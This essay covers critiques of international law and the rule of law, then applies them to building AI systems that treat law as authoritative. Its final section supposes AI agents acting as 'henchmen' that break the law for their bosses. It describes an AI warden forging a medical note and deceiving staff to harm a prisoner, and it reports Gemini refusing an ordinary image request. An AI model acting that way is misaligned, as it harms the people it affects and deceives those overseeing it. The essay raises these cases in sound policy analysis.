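Mutua (2000), in *What Is TWAIL?*, calls international law illegitimate and "a predatory system". He gives the movement, Third World Approaches to International Law, three aims: to expose how law maintains a racial hierarchy among nations, to design an alternative, and to end underdevelopment. He traces the movement to the 1955 conference of Asian and African states at Bandung, Indonesia, and hopes it will ally with critical race theorists, who he thinks describe the same hierarchy inside the United States.

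B. S. Chimni, an Indian legal scholar, puts more weight on class. In a 2004 article he argued that international institutions were becoming an "imperial global state" that served a transnational capitalist class, some of whose members live in poor countries. An Indian industrialist may gain from a trade rule that ruins an Indian farmer. Large groups rarely want only one thing, which is a problem for Mutua's version and for Derrick Bell's talk of "white interests", but not for Chimni's. Gathii (2011), in *TWAIL*, describes the movement as a network that has never tried to adopt a single position.

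### Who can block a decision

The UN has 193 members, but only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can veto Security Council resolutions, which can impose sanctions and authorise war. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to April 2026. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. Mutua thinks the UN gives cover to Western dominance, but the veto looks more like a privilege of great powers than of the West, because the three Western members cast fewer than half of the vetoes. Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Russia and China blocked an American draft that 11 of the 15 members supported.

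People without a state have the least say in international law. Morocco annexed Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, in 1975. In 1991 the UN set up a mission to help prepare a referendum on the territory's future, but the referendum has never taken place. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States proposed ending the mission and endorsing Moroccan sovereignty, which Russia vetoed. A Russian proposal to extend the mission then got only three votes, so the mission lapsed. The Sahrawi people, whose future was at stake, had no vote at any point.

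The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in crisis on condition that they change their policies, weights votes roughly by the size of each member's economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), major decisions need 85 per cent of the votes and the United States has 16.49 per cent, so the other 190 members can't make such a decision without it. Approving a loan takes only half the votes, so the United States can't block one alone, but it may still influence loans informally. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) mentions several studies suggesting that American allies get better terms.

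In *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques worked out what would happen if the IMF redistributed all its votes using its own formula.

| | Share of votes now | Share under the IMF's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 16.49% | 13.99% |
| China | 6.08% | 13.84% |
| Needed to block a major decision | just over 15% | just over 15% |

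The United States would lose its veto, but it can use that veto to block the change. The formula wouldn't help the weakest members much either. Developing regions outside Asia would lose votes, because any system that follows economic size favours large economies. Defenders of weighted voting say those who put up the money should control it. That is a good argument for letting them decide how much to lend, but a weaker one for letting them decide how a borrower should run its economy.

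Reform is no easier at the World Bank. Vestergaard and Wade found that when the Bank raises new capital, any shareholder can veto a reduction in its share of the votes.

### When the majority wrote new rules

By the 1970s the former colonies had a majority in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote. In 1974 they used it to call for a New International Economic Order, which would give them better prices for raw materials and more control over foreign companies. That December the Assembly adopted the Charter of Economic Rights and Duties of States by 120 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions. The United States, Britain and West Germany voted against it.

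The sharpest dispute was over what a government owed a foreign company after nationalising its property. The United States demanded prompt payment of the full value. Under the Charter, the government should pay "appropriate" compensation, and its own courts would settle disputes unless both sides agreed otherwise.

After Libya nationalised the oil concessions of two American companies, the arbitrator René-Jean Dupuy ruled in the companies' favour in 1977. He held that the Charter's rule on compensation was not binding, because the main Western economies had rejected it. He did accept a milder resolution from 1962, which both rich and poor countries had supported.

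Anghie points out that Western governments said new rules couldn't bind them without their agreement, yet held the former colonies to old rules they had never agreed to. The governments argued that accepting those rules was a condition of becoming a sovereign state. That argument relies on Locke's idea of tacit consent, and Hume's objection applies to it because a new country had no other system of states to join, just as the passenger carried aboard asleep had no other ship.

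The West could reasonably answer that most Assembly resolutions are only recommendations under the UN Charter, which also protects small countries from a hostile majority. One vote per state doesn't give people an equal say either, since Nauru's vote counts as much as India's. The new order also faced economic obstacles, because oil exporters wanted high prices that hurt poor importers, and the debt crisis of 1982 left many governments in need of loans. So a large majority couldn't change the rules against the will of the richest states, but the law was only one of the reasons.

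Many of the same governments later signed investment treaties that gave foreign companies much of the protection the Charter had denied them. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman attributed this to competition between countries in a 1998 article. Suppose ten countries each attract $1 billion of foreign investment. If one promises investors special protection, it may draw $500 million from the rest, so each has a reason to sign. Once all ten have signed, each may be back at $1 billion, with less control over the companies. They would do better as a group if none signed, but like Olson's sugar growers, they can't easily hold one another to that.

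Investment treaties usually let an investor take a government to private arbitrators, while the government can rarely start a case against the investor. By the UN trade body's count, states have won about 37 per cent of concluded cases and investors about 28 per cent, with most of the others settled or dropped. The system is less balanced than these figures may suggest, because a state that wins only avoids paying. In 2019 arbitrators ordered Pakistan to pay about $5.8 billion to a company it had denied a mining lease, nearly as much as the $6 billion the IMF agreed to lend it that year. Rich countries get sued too, and Spain has faced dozens of claims over cuts to its renewable energy subsidies. Supporters say that investors need protection from biased local courts and that poor countries get more investment as a result, though studies disagree about how much more.

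### A treaty that companies drafted

TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), requires members to grant patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines. Before it took effect in 1995, many developing countries didn't allow patents on medicines, so local firms could make cheap copies.

The political scientist Susan Sell traced the agreement to a committee of about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, formed in 1986. Working with business groups in Europe and Japan, the committee gave governments a detailed proposal in 1988, and the final treaty contained most of what it wanted. This is better evidence of industry influence than most of the studies of Congress provide, because the proposal came before the treaty and can be compared with it. But it doesn't prove the companies alone caused the treaty, since the American government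 already wanted stronger patents and had threatened several countries with trade sanctions.

Developing countries did formally consent. They accepted TRIPS as part of a package that promised them better access to markets for their textiles and farm goods, and countries that refused it couldn't join the WTO. They later won some relief on medicines. Around 2000, patented AIDS treatment cost more than $10,000 a year per patient, and an Indian company offered copies for $350. In 2001, African governments and health campaigners got the WTO to confirm that TRIPS allowed countries to license cheap versions of patented drugs.

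### Who wrote the Universal Declaration?

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Only four of the UN's 58 members were African: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa, where a white minority ruled. Most other Africans lived under European governments, which did not consult them on the vote. Mutua accepts that human rights law is arguably a benign part of international law, but thinks it is rooted in "an arrogant Eurocentric rhetoric".

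The drafting history of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights doesn't fit that description very well. Charles Malik of Lebanon and P. C. Chang of China were among the most influential drafters. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile pressed for the rights to work and to social security, and the first draft borrowed from Latin American constitutions. Hansa Mehta of India, whom the British had jailed for her part in the independence movement, got "all men" changed to "all human beings". Malik and Chang both had doctorates from American universities, so a critic could call them products of the West. But several founders of TWAIL also studied or taught at American universities, and few people would say this disqualifies them from speaking about the Third World.

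The Declaration's treatment of colonialism was a compromise. Its second article forbids any distinction based on whether a person's territory is independent, so colonial subjects had the same rights as their rulers. But the Declaration contains no right of peoples to govern themselves. Newly independent states put that right at the start of the two human rights treaties of 1966, which, unlike the Declaration, bind the countries that join them.

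Anticolonial movements used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights anyway. Nationalists in Cameroon, which Britain and France ran under UN supervision, cited it in petitions to the UN, and the Bandung conference endorsed it. Samuel Moyn has argued that anticolonial leaders cared more about self-determination than about individual rights. He may be right about their priorities, but they still quoted the Declaration against the governments that had voted for it. Most Africans had no say in 1948, and later endorsements supply only part of the missing consent, since many of the governments that gave them were not elected.

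### What weak states gain

Poor countries have sometimes changed important rules. In 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru claimed control of the sea for 200 nautical miles from their coasts, against the objections of countries with large fishing fleets. The UN's 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave every coastal state rights over the fish and minerals in such a zone. It helped that the United States and France, with long coastlines and many islands, also gained a great deal. The convention also called for sharing the profits of deep-sea mining, but the United States opposed this, and a 1994 agreement weakened those terms. Both results fit Bell's principle of interest convergence.

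Critics also accuse TWAIL of saying too little about what postcolonial governments do to their own people. This is unfair to Anghie, who writes about their brutality towards women, minorities and the poor. Mutua, too, calls for democracy within Third World states. But Mutua's definition requires TWAIL scholarship to aim to relieve a harm that the Third World suffers from an unjust international order. A government's massacre of its own citizens for its own reasons fits that definition badly, and so does Morocco's annexation of another former colony. Mutua also calls Third World leaders and scholars who accept the present system a "betrayer class", which makes honest disagreement look like treachery.

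The movement's members disagree about what to do with international law. Mutua's account of the movement includes both moderate reformers and radicals who want to transform international law completely. Anghie reports that some scholars want the Third World to abandon it, but he rejects this because it would leave international law to the powerful. He seems right, since a poor country that stopped using international law would still face the countries that use it.

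### Climate, tax and a criminal court

In 2019 law students from Pacific islands began campaigning to bring climate change before the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Vanuatu took up the idea, and the General Assembly asked the Court for its opinion. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, under customary law as well as treaties, and that a state that breaches this duty may owe compensation. The opinion isn't binding, but lawyers can cite it in cases that lead to binding rulings. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the main climate treaty, but on the Court's reasoning the customary duty would still apply to it.

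African governments have tried to move international tax rule-making from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, to the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly approved terms for a new tax convention by 119 votes to 9, with 43 abstentions, and the United States walked out of the talks two months later. As with the New International Economic Order, the majority can write the text but can't bind countries that refuse it. It has somewhat more leverage this time, because a government can tax business done on its own territory without American permission, though it may face American tariffs if it does.

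The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, tried only Africans in its first two decades. TWAIL scholars often cite this as proof of bias, although African governments had themselves referred several of the situations to the Court. In November 2024 its judges issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The United States, which has never joined the Court, responded with sanctions, which by the end of 2025 covered eight judges and three prosecutors. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, said that American companies had closed his accounts and that even European banks had become wary of him.

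## Can law bind the powerful who make it?

The United States had never agreed to obey the International Criminal Court judges it sanctioned, but rulers are in a different position with their own laws. Under the *rule of law*, a government has to obey its own general rules, while under *rule by law* it uses rules to control other people and ignores them when it likes. If law mainly serves those in power, one might expect to find only rule by law.

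The Marxist historian E. P. Thompson, who worked closely with Douglas Hay, came to a different conclusion. His *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, named after poachers who blackened their faces. Parliament passed the act within weeks, creating about fifty capital offences, such as hunting deer in disguise and cutting down planted trees. Thompson traced it to a small group of Whig politicians and courtiers with interests in the royal forests, where local people claimed old rights to graze animals and cut turf. The act was class legislation, but Thompson rejected the conclusion many readers expected, that law is only a mask for power.

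Thompson replied that law cannot make power look fair, as the legitimation thesis says it does, if the law is always visibly unjust. It can do so only if courts follow their own rules, and those rules will sometimes protect people the government does not want protected. In 1794, for example, London juries acquitted three radicals whom the government had prosecuted for treason. Thompson called effective limits on power "an unqualified human good".

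Many on the left treated this as a betrayal. Cole (2001), in *An Unqualified Human Good*, argues that they misread Thompson, who only wanted to distinguish rulers who can do whatever they like from rulers constrained by legal rules, whatever the rules say and wherever they came from. On this reading, the Black Act could be a wicked law and still be better than letting Whig ministers hang anyone they chose.

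The word "sometimes" is a weak point in Thompson's argument, because a ruling class might need to restrain itself only rarely to maintain its rule. A review of his book in The New York Review of Books called the occasional punishment of a member of that class "shrewd tokenism".

In *The Rule of Law*, a review of Thompson's book, Horwitz (1977) accepted that the rule of law restrains power but objected that it also stops people from using power to do good. For example, the Supreme Court struck down the minimum wage for women in Washington, D.C., in 1923. Horwitz also thought the rule of law entrenches inequality, because it teaches people to judge procedures instead of results, and the rich and shrewd are better at using procedures.

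Marc Galanter's account of repeat players supports the second objection, though their advantage in court is often modest. The first objection depends on who would use the extra power. A mayor who can ignore property law could move homeless families into empty flats, or give the flats to his cousins. Horwitz's argument is strong against calling the rule of law an *unqualified* good, but it doesn't show that people would be better off without it. Krygier (2007), in *The Rule of Law*, argues more cautiously that the rule of law is a very good thing that may have dark sides, as families do.

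### When two groups have to resist together

Rulers might accept limits to look fair, as Thompson argued, or because they could lose their position by breaking them. Barry Weingast's 1997 paper *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* models the second reason as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens.

Suppose that the groups are farmers and merchants, each with property worth 8, and that holding office is worth 2 to the ruler. The ruler tries to seize 3 from the farmers. Resisting costs a group 1. If both groups resist, the seizure fails and the ruler loses office. Otherwise the seizure succeeds.

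| What happens | Ruler | Farmers | Merchants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No seizure | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Seizure, nobody resists | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Seizure, only farmers resist | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Seizure, only merchants resist | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Seizure, both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The merchants are better off by 1 if they stay at home, whatever the farmers do. The farmers can work this out, and since resisting alone would only leave them worse off by another 1, they give in as well.

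The merchants may decide differently if the ruler could attack them next year and the farmers will help only those who helped them. Giving up 1 now to avoid losing 3 later makes sense if they think their chance of being next is above one in three. If the ruler expects both groups to resist, a seizure would cut his payoff from 2 to 0, so he leaves everyone alone and nobody has to resist. But another possible result is that the ruler robs the farmers every year and gives the merchants a share.

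Law helps both groups know when to act. If the farmers think a new road tax is theft and the merchants think it is an ordinary tax, the farmers will resist alone and lose. A published rule that the king may not raise taxes without Parliament gives both groups the same test for when to resist. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) develops this idea that law coordinates people's own efforts to enforce it.

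Weingast applied the game to England. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked the Whigs with Tory support, but James II then turned on the Tories too. The two parties joined to replace him, and in 1689 Parliament listed things that no king could lawfully do. Hume complained that the few hundred people in this Parliament had decided for ten million. The game explains why the new limits protected them but did little for forest labourers. When the Whigs passed the Black Act in 1723, they didn't need the labourers' help against anyone.

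### Limits that rulers want

A ruler may also want limits on his power because they make his promises believable. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises to reward them later. Once he wins, he will be tempted to keep the rewards for himself. Supporters who foresee this won't fight for him unless they can act together to remove a leader who cheats any one of them. The leader is therefore stronger if he lets them form a body that could remove him.

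William Landes and Richard Posner applied similar reasoning to legislators in "The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective" (1975). Suppose the sugar growers' import limit brings them $3 billion a year. If judges did whatever the current Congress wanted, the next Congress could have them interpret the limit away, so the growers could count on only two years' profit, or $6 billion. If independent judges enforce the law as the Congress that passed it intended, and repeal is difficult enough that the law lasts twenty years, it is worth $60 billion before interest, and legislators can ask the growers for much more in return for passing it.

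On this view, judicial independence is part of the bargain that politicians offer. But judges who don't answer to politicians have little reason to honour politicians' bargains, and legislatures in many countries without independent courts still do favours for industries. Mark Ramseyer pointed out in 1994 that Japan's Liberal Democrats, who governed almost without interruption from 1955 to 1993, kept considerable control over judges' careers. He suggested that politicians leave courts alone mainly when they expect to lose elections.

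Tom Ginsburg developed this into an *insurance theory* in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003). Suppose a party expects a strong court to do it 20 units of harm for each term it holds office, by blocking its policies, and 40 units of good for each term in opposition, by stopping its rivals from jailing its leaders. With a 60 per cent chance of holding office, its expected harm is 12 and its expected benefit is 16, so it wants the court. With an 80 per cent chance, the harm is 16 and the benefit is 8, so it doesn't.

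Ginsburg's cases fit this fairly well. When South Korean politicians wrote a new constitution in 1987, none of the main rivals could be sure of winning the presidency, and they created a strong constitutional court. In April 2025 that court unanimously removed President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had declared martial law. In Mongolia the former Communists dominated the drafting, and parliament got the power to reject some of the court's initial rulings.

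But a party that fears losing can also insure itself by appointing loyal judges. Poland's Law and Justice party packed the constitutional court after winning in 2015, and its appointees obstructed the government that took over in 2023. The theory is better at explaining why politicians want a court that will protect them than why they would want an impartial one.

All these explanations support part of the critics' case, because in each one legal limits come from the interests of powerful people. They explain less about a law's content, since a limit that someone accepts for selfish reasons may still protect his opponents.

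### Chile and Egypt

Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship is a good test because its opponents had so little power. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002), Robert Barros used the junta's records to show that law constrained it. The junta consisted of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police, who could pass laws only if all four agreed. The smaller services wanted this rule because they feared that Pinochet, who commanded the army, would dominate them.

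Chile's 1980 constitution set up a court to review new laws. It also required a plebiscite on another eight-year term for the junta's candidate, eventually Pinochet. The junta drafted a bill under which an independent electoral tribunal would start work only after that vote, but in 1985 the court held that the tribunal had to supervise the plebiscite too. In 1988 Pinochet lost by roughly 56 per cent to 44, and the other commanders refused to help him stay in power.

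This fits Myerson and Weingast well, since the commanders could resist together and could tell from the constitution when Pinochet had gone too far. It supports Thompson less, because the unanimity rule restrained Pinochet from the start, when most of the bargaining was secret and could hardly have impressed the public. The limits did almost nothing to protect the regime's prisoners. The dictatorship killed more than 3,000 people. Between 1973 and 1983, church lawyers filed about 5,400 petitions for *habeas corpus* (an order to justify or end someone's detention), and the courts rejected all but ten.

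Egypt's government needed private investment. Tamir Moustafa's *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007) explains that Anwar Sadat's government created the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979 partly to reassure businesses, which remembered how Gamal Abdel Nasser had nationalised private companies. Businesses had little reason to trust a promise from Sadat not to nationalise more companies unless someone could enforce it.

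The court protected property, but it could also rule on other laws, and opposition parties and human rights groups soon used it to challenge them. It ruled against election laws in 1987 and 1990, and both times Hosni Mubarak's government dissolved parliament and held new elections. In 2000 it required judges to supervise voting. Yet the court avoided challenging the regime's most important powers, and in 1993 it allowed the president to send civilians to military courts. Its rulings still became too troublesome for Mubarak, who appointed a chief justice from outside the court in 2001 and added new judges. Few investors were likely to leave Egypt over an election law, since what they had wanted was protection for their property.

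### The dual state

Ernst Fraenkel, a labour lawyer who practised in Berlin until he fled in 1938, had seen a harsher version of this division. In *The Dual State* (1941), he argued that Nazi Germany had two systems of government. In the *normative state*, courts applied the old civil law, so a factory owner could still sue a customer for an unpaid bill. In the *prerogative state*, the party and the police did what they liked, and courts could not review orders from the Gestapo, the secret police.

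Fraenkel thought the regime kept the normative state because a capitalist economy needs predictable contracts. But the authorities could call any dispute political and take it away from the courts, so a contract was secure only as long as no official chose to intervene. Jews, whom the regime treated as enemies, gradually lost legal protection even in business.

Fraenkel's book complicates the claim that the powerful need law, because they may need it only for some purposes and can keep it for those if they decide where it applies. In a 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, Aziz Huq warned that the United States was developing a dual state of its own.

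### American courts and the president

*Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports an Associated Press review of the second Trump administration's first 15 months. In at least 31 lawsuits over matters such as layoffs, deportations and spending cuts, district judges ruled that the administration was violating a court order. That is about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations during the full term of any other recent administration, including Trump's first.

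Irish Legal News' *Trump administration accused of flouting court rulings in over 50 cases* describes a Washington Post count from July 2025 that gives a much higher rate of 57 in 165 cases, or about 35 per cent. The Post counted accusations, while the Associated Press counted judges' findings. The Associated Press's lower figure is more reliable as a minimum, but it doesn't prove that the administration complied in the other seven-eighths of cases, because it's possible that nobody asked a judge to check.

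Government defiance of court orders has been a particular problem for immigrants who challenge their detention. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, had found 300 such cases by 3 April 2026 and more than 350 by 9 April, though some of the added cases may be older ones found later. Pompilio, in *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases*, explains that the tracker includes a case only if a judge found that the government broke a specific order. Violations range from a missed filing to moving a detainee out of the district. The tracker doesn't count the orders that officials obeyed, so it can't show how often they disobey.

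The White House says it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones. In 15 of the 31 policy lawsuits, a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the judge could do about the violation, or did both. But American law generally requires people to obey a court order, even a wrong one, until a higher court lifts it. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied that rule to Martin Luther King, who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, against a judge's order. It upheld his contempt conviction without deciding whether the order was constitutional. If presidents don't have to follow the rule that protesters do, the United States has rule by law in such cases.

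These reversals also make resistance harder to coordinate, because in Weingast's game both groups need to recognise the same violation. When Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled against holding immigrants without bond, a senior official said the ruling wasn't binding elsewhere, and an appeals court later decided that Sykes had probably gone too far. Many people won't know whom to believe. Thanawala counted 22 Democratic and 7 Republican appointees among the judges who found violations. That imbalance probably comes partly from where the plaintiffs chose to sue, but it makes it easier for the president's supporters to dismiss the findings as partisan.

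Huq's warning fits the detention cases best, because immigrants have few powerful allies and the government can move them quickly. But American judges still hear these cases, and officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 policy lawsuits, which nobody could have expected from suing the Gestapo.

### Courts around the world

The World Justice Project, which measures the rule of law in 143 countries, published its latest index on 21 October 2026. Scores fell in 62 per cent of the countries, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polska liderem odnowy. Wskaźnik Praworządności WJP 2026* (2026). The World Justice Project's *Global Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens* (2025) reports declines in 68 per cent of countries in the previous edition. Even a tiny fall counts as a decline in these figures, and the index relies on surveys of households and experts, so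 it measures how people experience and perceive the law.

The courts' ability to limit the government fell in 63 per cent of countries, while access to civil courts improved in about half. That looks a little like Fraenkel's division, with ordinary disputes doing better than disputes with the state, but government interference in civil justice also got worse in 64 per cent of countries.

International IDEA's *Global Democracy Report* (2026) found that judicial independence worldwide was at a 36-year low in 2025, and that in the United States it was at its lowest since the organisation's records began in 1975. Such declines can be reversed. Poland, where voters put the Law and Justice party out of government in 2023, has improved by 4.22 per cent over three years in the World Justice Project's index, more than any other country.

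### Whom the limits protect

Law seems to constrain a ruler most when he depends on people who could desert him and who can agree that he has broken a rule. Pinochet needed the other commanders, and everyone could see whether he had accepted the plebiscite result. Mubarak needed investors, but they had little reason to leave over what he did to the court in 2001. Rulers also depend on the officials who carry out their orders, which is partly why some researchers hope that law-following AI would restrain governments.

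People whom the ruler doesn't need can still benefit if the same rule covers them. The navy couldn't get an honest count of the Chilean plebiscite without the opposition getting one too. Detention rules are much easier to vary by group, because a government can give businessmen a fair hearing and send suspected terrorists to a military court. Parliament did something similar in the Black Act by choosing crimes that landowners were unlikely to commit.

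## What follows for an AI system built to treat existing law as authoritative?

Pinochet had to accept his defeat in 1988 because the other commanders wouldn't help him stay in power. A government that ran its police, prisons and tax offices with AI systems would need fewer people's help, so it would matter a lot whether those systems obeyed unlawful orders. This is one reason some researchers want developers to build AI systems that follow the law, an approach called *legal alignment*. If the critics of law are right, though, such systems could also enforce unfair rules more thoroughly than people have. How serious that problem is depends on what the system uses law for.

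### Commands, evidence and method

A system can treat laws as commands. It then refuses to commit fraud, whatever its user wants and however small the chance of getting caught. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, should treat laws this way and serve their users loyally but only within the law.

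A system can also treat law as evidence of what a society values, and consult it even where no rule applies. John Nay supported this use, arguing that law is the most legitimate source of societal values. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, suggests that a system could learn from what governments pay for. It might conclude that Americans value schooling for children more than classes for adults, and local sports teams more than graffiti artists. It could also infer values that go beyond a rule's exact terms. For example, it might infer from a ban on selling alcohol to anyone under 21 that a bottle of vodka is a legal but poor present for a twenty-first birthday.

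Legal reasoning can be useful even to a system that ignores the content of particular laws. Developers give their models written principles such as "respect privacy", which leave many cases open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares a model in this position to a judge. Both extend patterns from past examples to a new case and need a way to choose when several answers fit. If a user asked who runs an anonymous social media account, a model that reasoned like a judge would compare the request with earlier privacy cases and interpret the principle in light of its purpose.

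Kolt and colleagues cover both obedience and legal reasoning in their survey. They also suggest copying legal relationships, such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. In Boeglin's example, an assistant that books hotels should not choose a worse room because its developer earns a bigger commission on it. Most of the critics' objections don't affect this proposal, because it protects the user from a more powerful company.

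### Which objections matter for which use

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each objection weakens each use of law.

| Objection | Law as commands | Law as evidence of values | Law as a method of reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting cycles and agenda control | Little | A lot: most people may have preferred another law | Some: the legislature may have had no view on the question |
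| Lobbying and capture | Some | A lot: the law may show only what an industry wanted | Little |
| Judges' freedom in open cases | Some: there may be no clear command | Some: rulings may reflect the judges' own values | A lot: accepted methods can support either side |
| Advantages of repeat players | Little | Some | A lot: published cases may be lopsided |
| Law makes inequality look fair | Some: a refusal may make a bad rule look respectable | A lot: law may have produced the values it seems to record | Little |
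| Neutral rules that preserve racial gaps | A lot: obedience carries the gaps forward | A lot | Some: courts often look only for intent |
| Standards modelled on men's lives | Some | Some | A lot: the "reasonable person" may not be typical |
| Unequal origins of international law | Some | Some | Little |
| Rulers who ignore their own rules | A lot: only the ruled have to obey | Some | Little |

Capture most weakens law's value as evidence of what people want. A law is good evidence of a value only if it probably wouldn't exist without that value. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that most people want to protect sugar growers. Congress has a 60 per cent chance of limiting sugar imports if they do, and still a 50 per cent chance if they don't, because the growers lobby for the limit. Learning that the limit exists then raises the observer's estimate only to about 55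 per cent. A ban on murder is much better evidence that most people object to murder, because a country where most people didn't object to it would rarely have a ban.

Boeglin's example of sports teams illustrates the problem. By Olson's logic, a few team owners could get a stadium subsidy even if most taxpayers would rather keep the money.

Capture does less to weaken the reasons for obeying a common set of rules. If an AI system that fills in customs forms ignored the sugar limit because the growers had bought it, the limit would still exist, and the system's owner would have an advantage over importers who complied. Hume thought a rule could be worth obeying even if nobody had consented to it, and many trade and traffic rules are like that.

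The objections about courts also apply to an AI system that borrows lawyers' methods. The more closely it follows precedent, as GPT-4o did in Posner and Saran's experiment, the more its answers will depend on which cases repeat players chose to fight.

### Reform for everyone, or nothing better

One complaint is that law is unrepresentative and protects existing power. Boeglin replies that people should reform bad laws for everyone, and that the flaws in law don't explain why AI should follow different rules from the ones people impose on themselves.

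This reply has some force as a defence of obedience, since a bad tax doesn't become fairer if only people with clever software escape it. But it doesn't support treating law as evidence of what is moral, because we don't expect people who obey the tax code to learn their morals from it. The reply also depends on a law having the same effect whoever obeys it, and Kolt and colleagues warn that AI might magnify legal biases as well as reproduce them. If police catch one speeding driver in a hundred, and cars then begin to report every offence, the same speed limit affects drivers very differently. Reform isn't equally available to everyone either, since the people who most need a law changed are often those who had the least influence when it passed.

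Boeglin also replies that an AI system has to follow some standards, and that any alternative to law is less workable and less legitimate. Boeglin admits that American democracy has gerrymandered districts, presidents who lost the popular vote and an unelected Supreme Court, but thinks rival moral theories have an even weaker claim to represent the public.

O'Keefe and colleagues similarly compare the law with the values that AI companies choose. In 2024, Google tried to make its Gemini image generator show a wider range of people. Gemini then produced racially diverse German soldiers of 1943, and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. People who disagree about what Gemini should draw can at least agree on where to look up the law, and courts can settle disputes about its meaning.

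Some company documents already refer to law. According to Kolt and colleagues, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. Anthropic's original constitution for its Claude models drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The revised version, published in January 2026, does not. It asks the model to treat conscience and basic decency as a backstop in case the law permits something catastrophic or changes for the worse. The public had no vote on this approach, though many people might prefer it to plain obedience.

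Boeglin's comparison is convincing if the choice is between law as a whole and a company's values as a whole. It's less convincing for a particular rule. A sugar quota isn't legitimate just because the legislature that passed it is more legitimate than Google. A company that adopts legal alignment also keeps a lot of power, because someone has to decide whether a system should follow the law where its developer, its servers or its user is located, which areas of law it should follow, and whether to read statutes literally or by their purpose. Courts and legislatures could make these decisions, but developers will make them until then.

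Some alternatives come from the public rather than from companies or philosophers. Kolt and colleagues mention projects that took principles for AI from people who had deliberated about them. These projects are small, but they gave participants a more direct say than most people ever have over a statute.

### Laws that nobody expects everyone to obey

Legislators don't expect perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the legal scholar Kent Greenawalt's observation that officials adopt simple rules that neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect to apply in full. A parent may speed to get an injured child to hospital, and a court may later excuse it. Police overlook many small offences, and eighteenth-century English juries often tried to spare thieves from hanging.

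Some people break laws openly in order to change them. In 1956 Alabama convicted Martin Luther King under an old anti-boycott law for helping to lead the Montgomery bus boycott. An AI assistant that obeyed every statute would have refused to write the boycott's leaflets. Kolt and colleagues cite their co-author, the philosopher Seth Lazar, for the view that the "resistibility" of law is "a feature, not a bug". If nobody could break a law, people with little influence over the legislature would lose one of their few ways to force it to reconsider.

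None of the main proposals requires perfect obedience. Boeglin wants systems to be guided by rules but not governed by them, and suggests they concentrate on laws that carry real penalties and that the authorities regularly enforce. This would make a system practical, but the system would also adopt the authorities' priorities. It would neglect people the police already neglect, such as women who need a restraining order enforced.

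### A core set of laws, and the AI prison warden

O'Keefe and colleagues would choose laws by their importance instead. They want AI agents to follow central parts of criminal and constitutional law and the basic rules about compensating people for injuries, and they care much less about jaywalking. They haven't settled on a full list, and they accept that an agent may sometimes have to do something that could turn out to be illegal.

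Capture is a weak objection to a core of laws like the bans on murder and torture, because those bans benefit both rich and poor people. It is a better objection to including every rule about theft and trespass, because, as Robert Hale pointed out, such rules protect whatever distribution of property already exists. Still, poor people also need protection from thieves.

O'Keefe and colleagues are most confident about law-following AI in government. Human officials who break the law risk prosecution, and a would-be dictator needs soldiers and clerks who might refuse to help. Neither fear of prison nor conscience restrains an *AI henchman*, the paper's term for an agent that breaks the law whenever this helps its boss and seems safe.

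Suppose a prisoner must take a medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his sight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to make the pharmacist stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system runs the prison and forges the note, he may have nobody to sue, because the system isn't a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and some states are immune from such lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to show that an agent follows the law before giving it this kind of power.

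People who think law mostly serves the powerful have good reason to support AI that treats existing law as authoritative, because such AI makes it harder for the most powerful to ignore the law. But it prevents only unlawful abuse. In Alabama in 1955, it would have enforced the segregation laws, perhaps more diligently than the police did.

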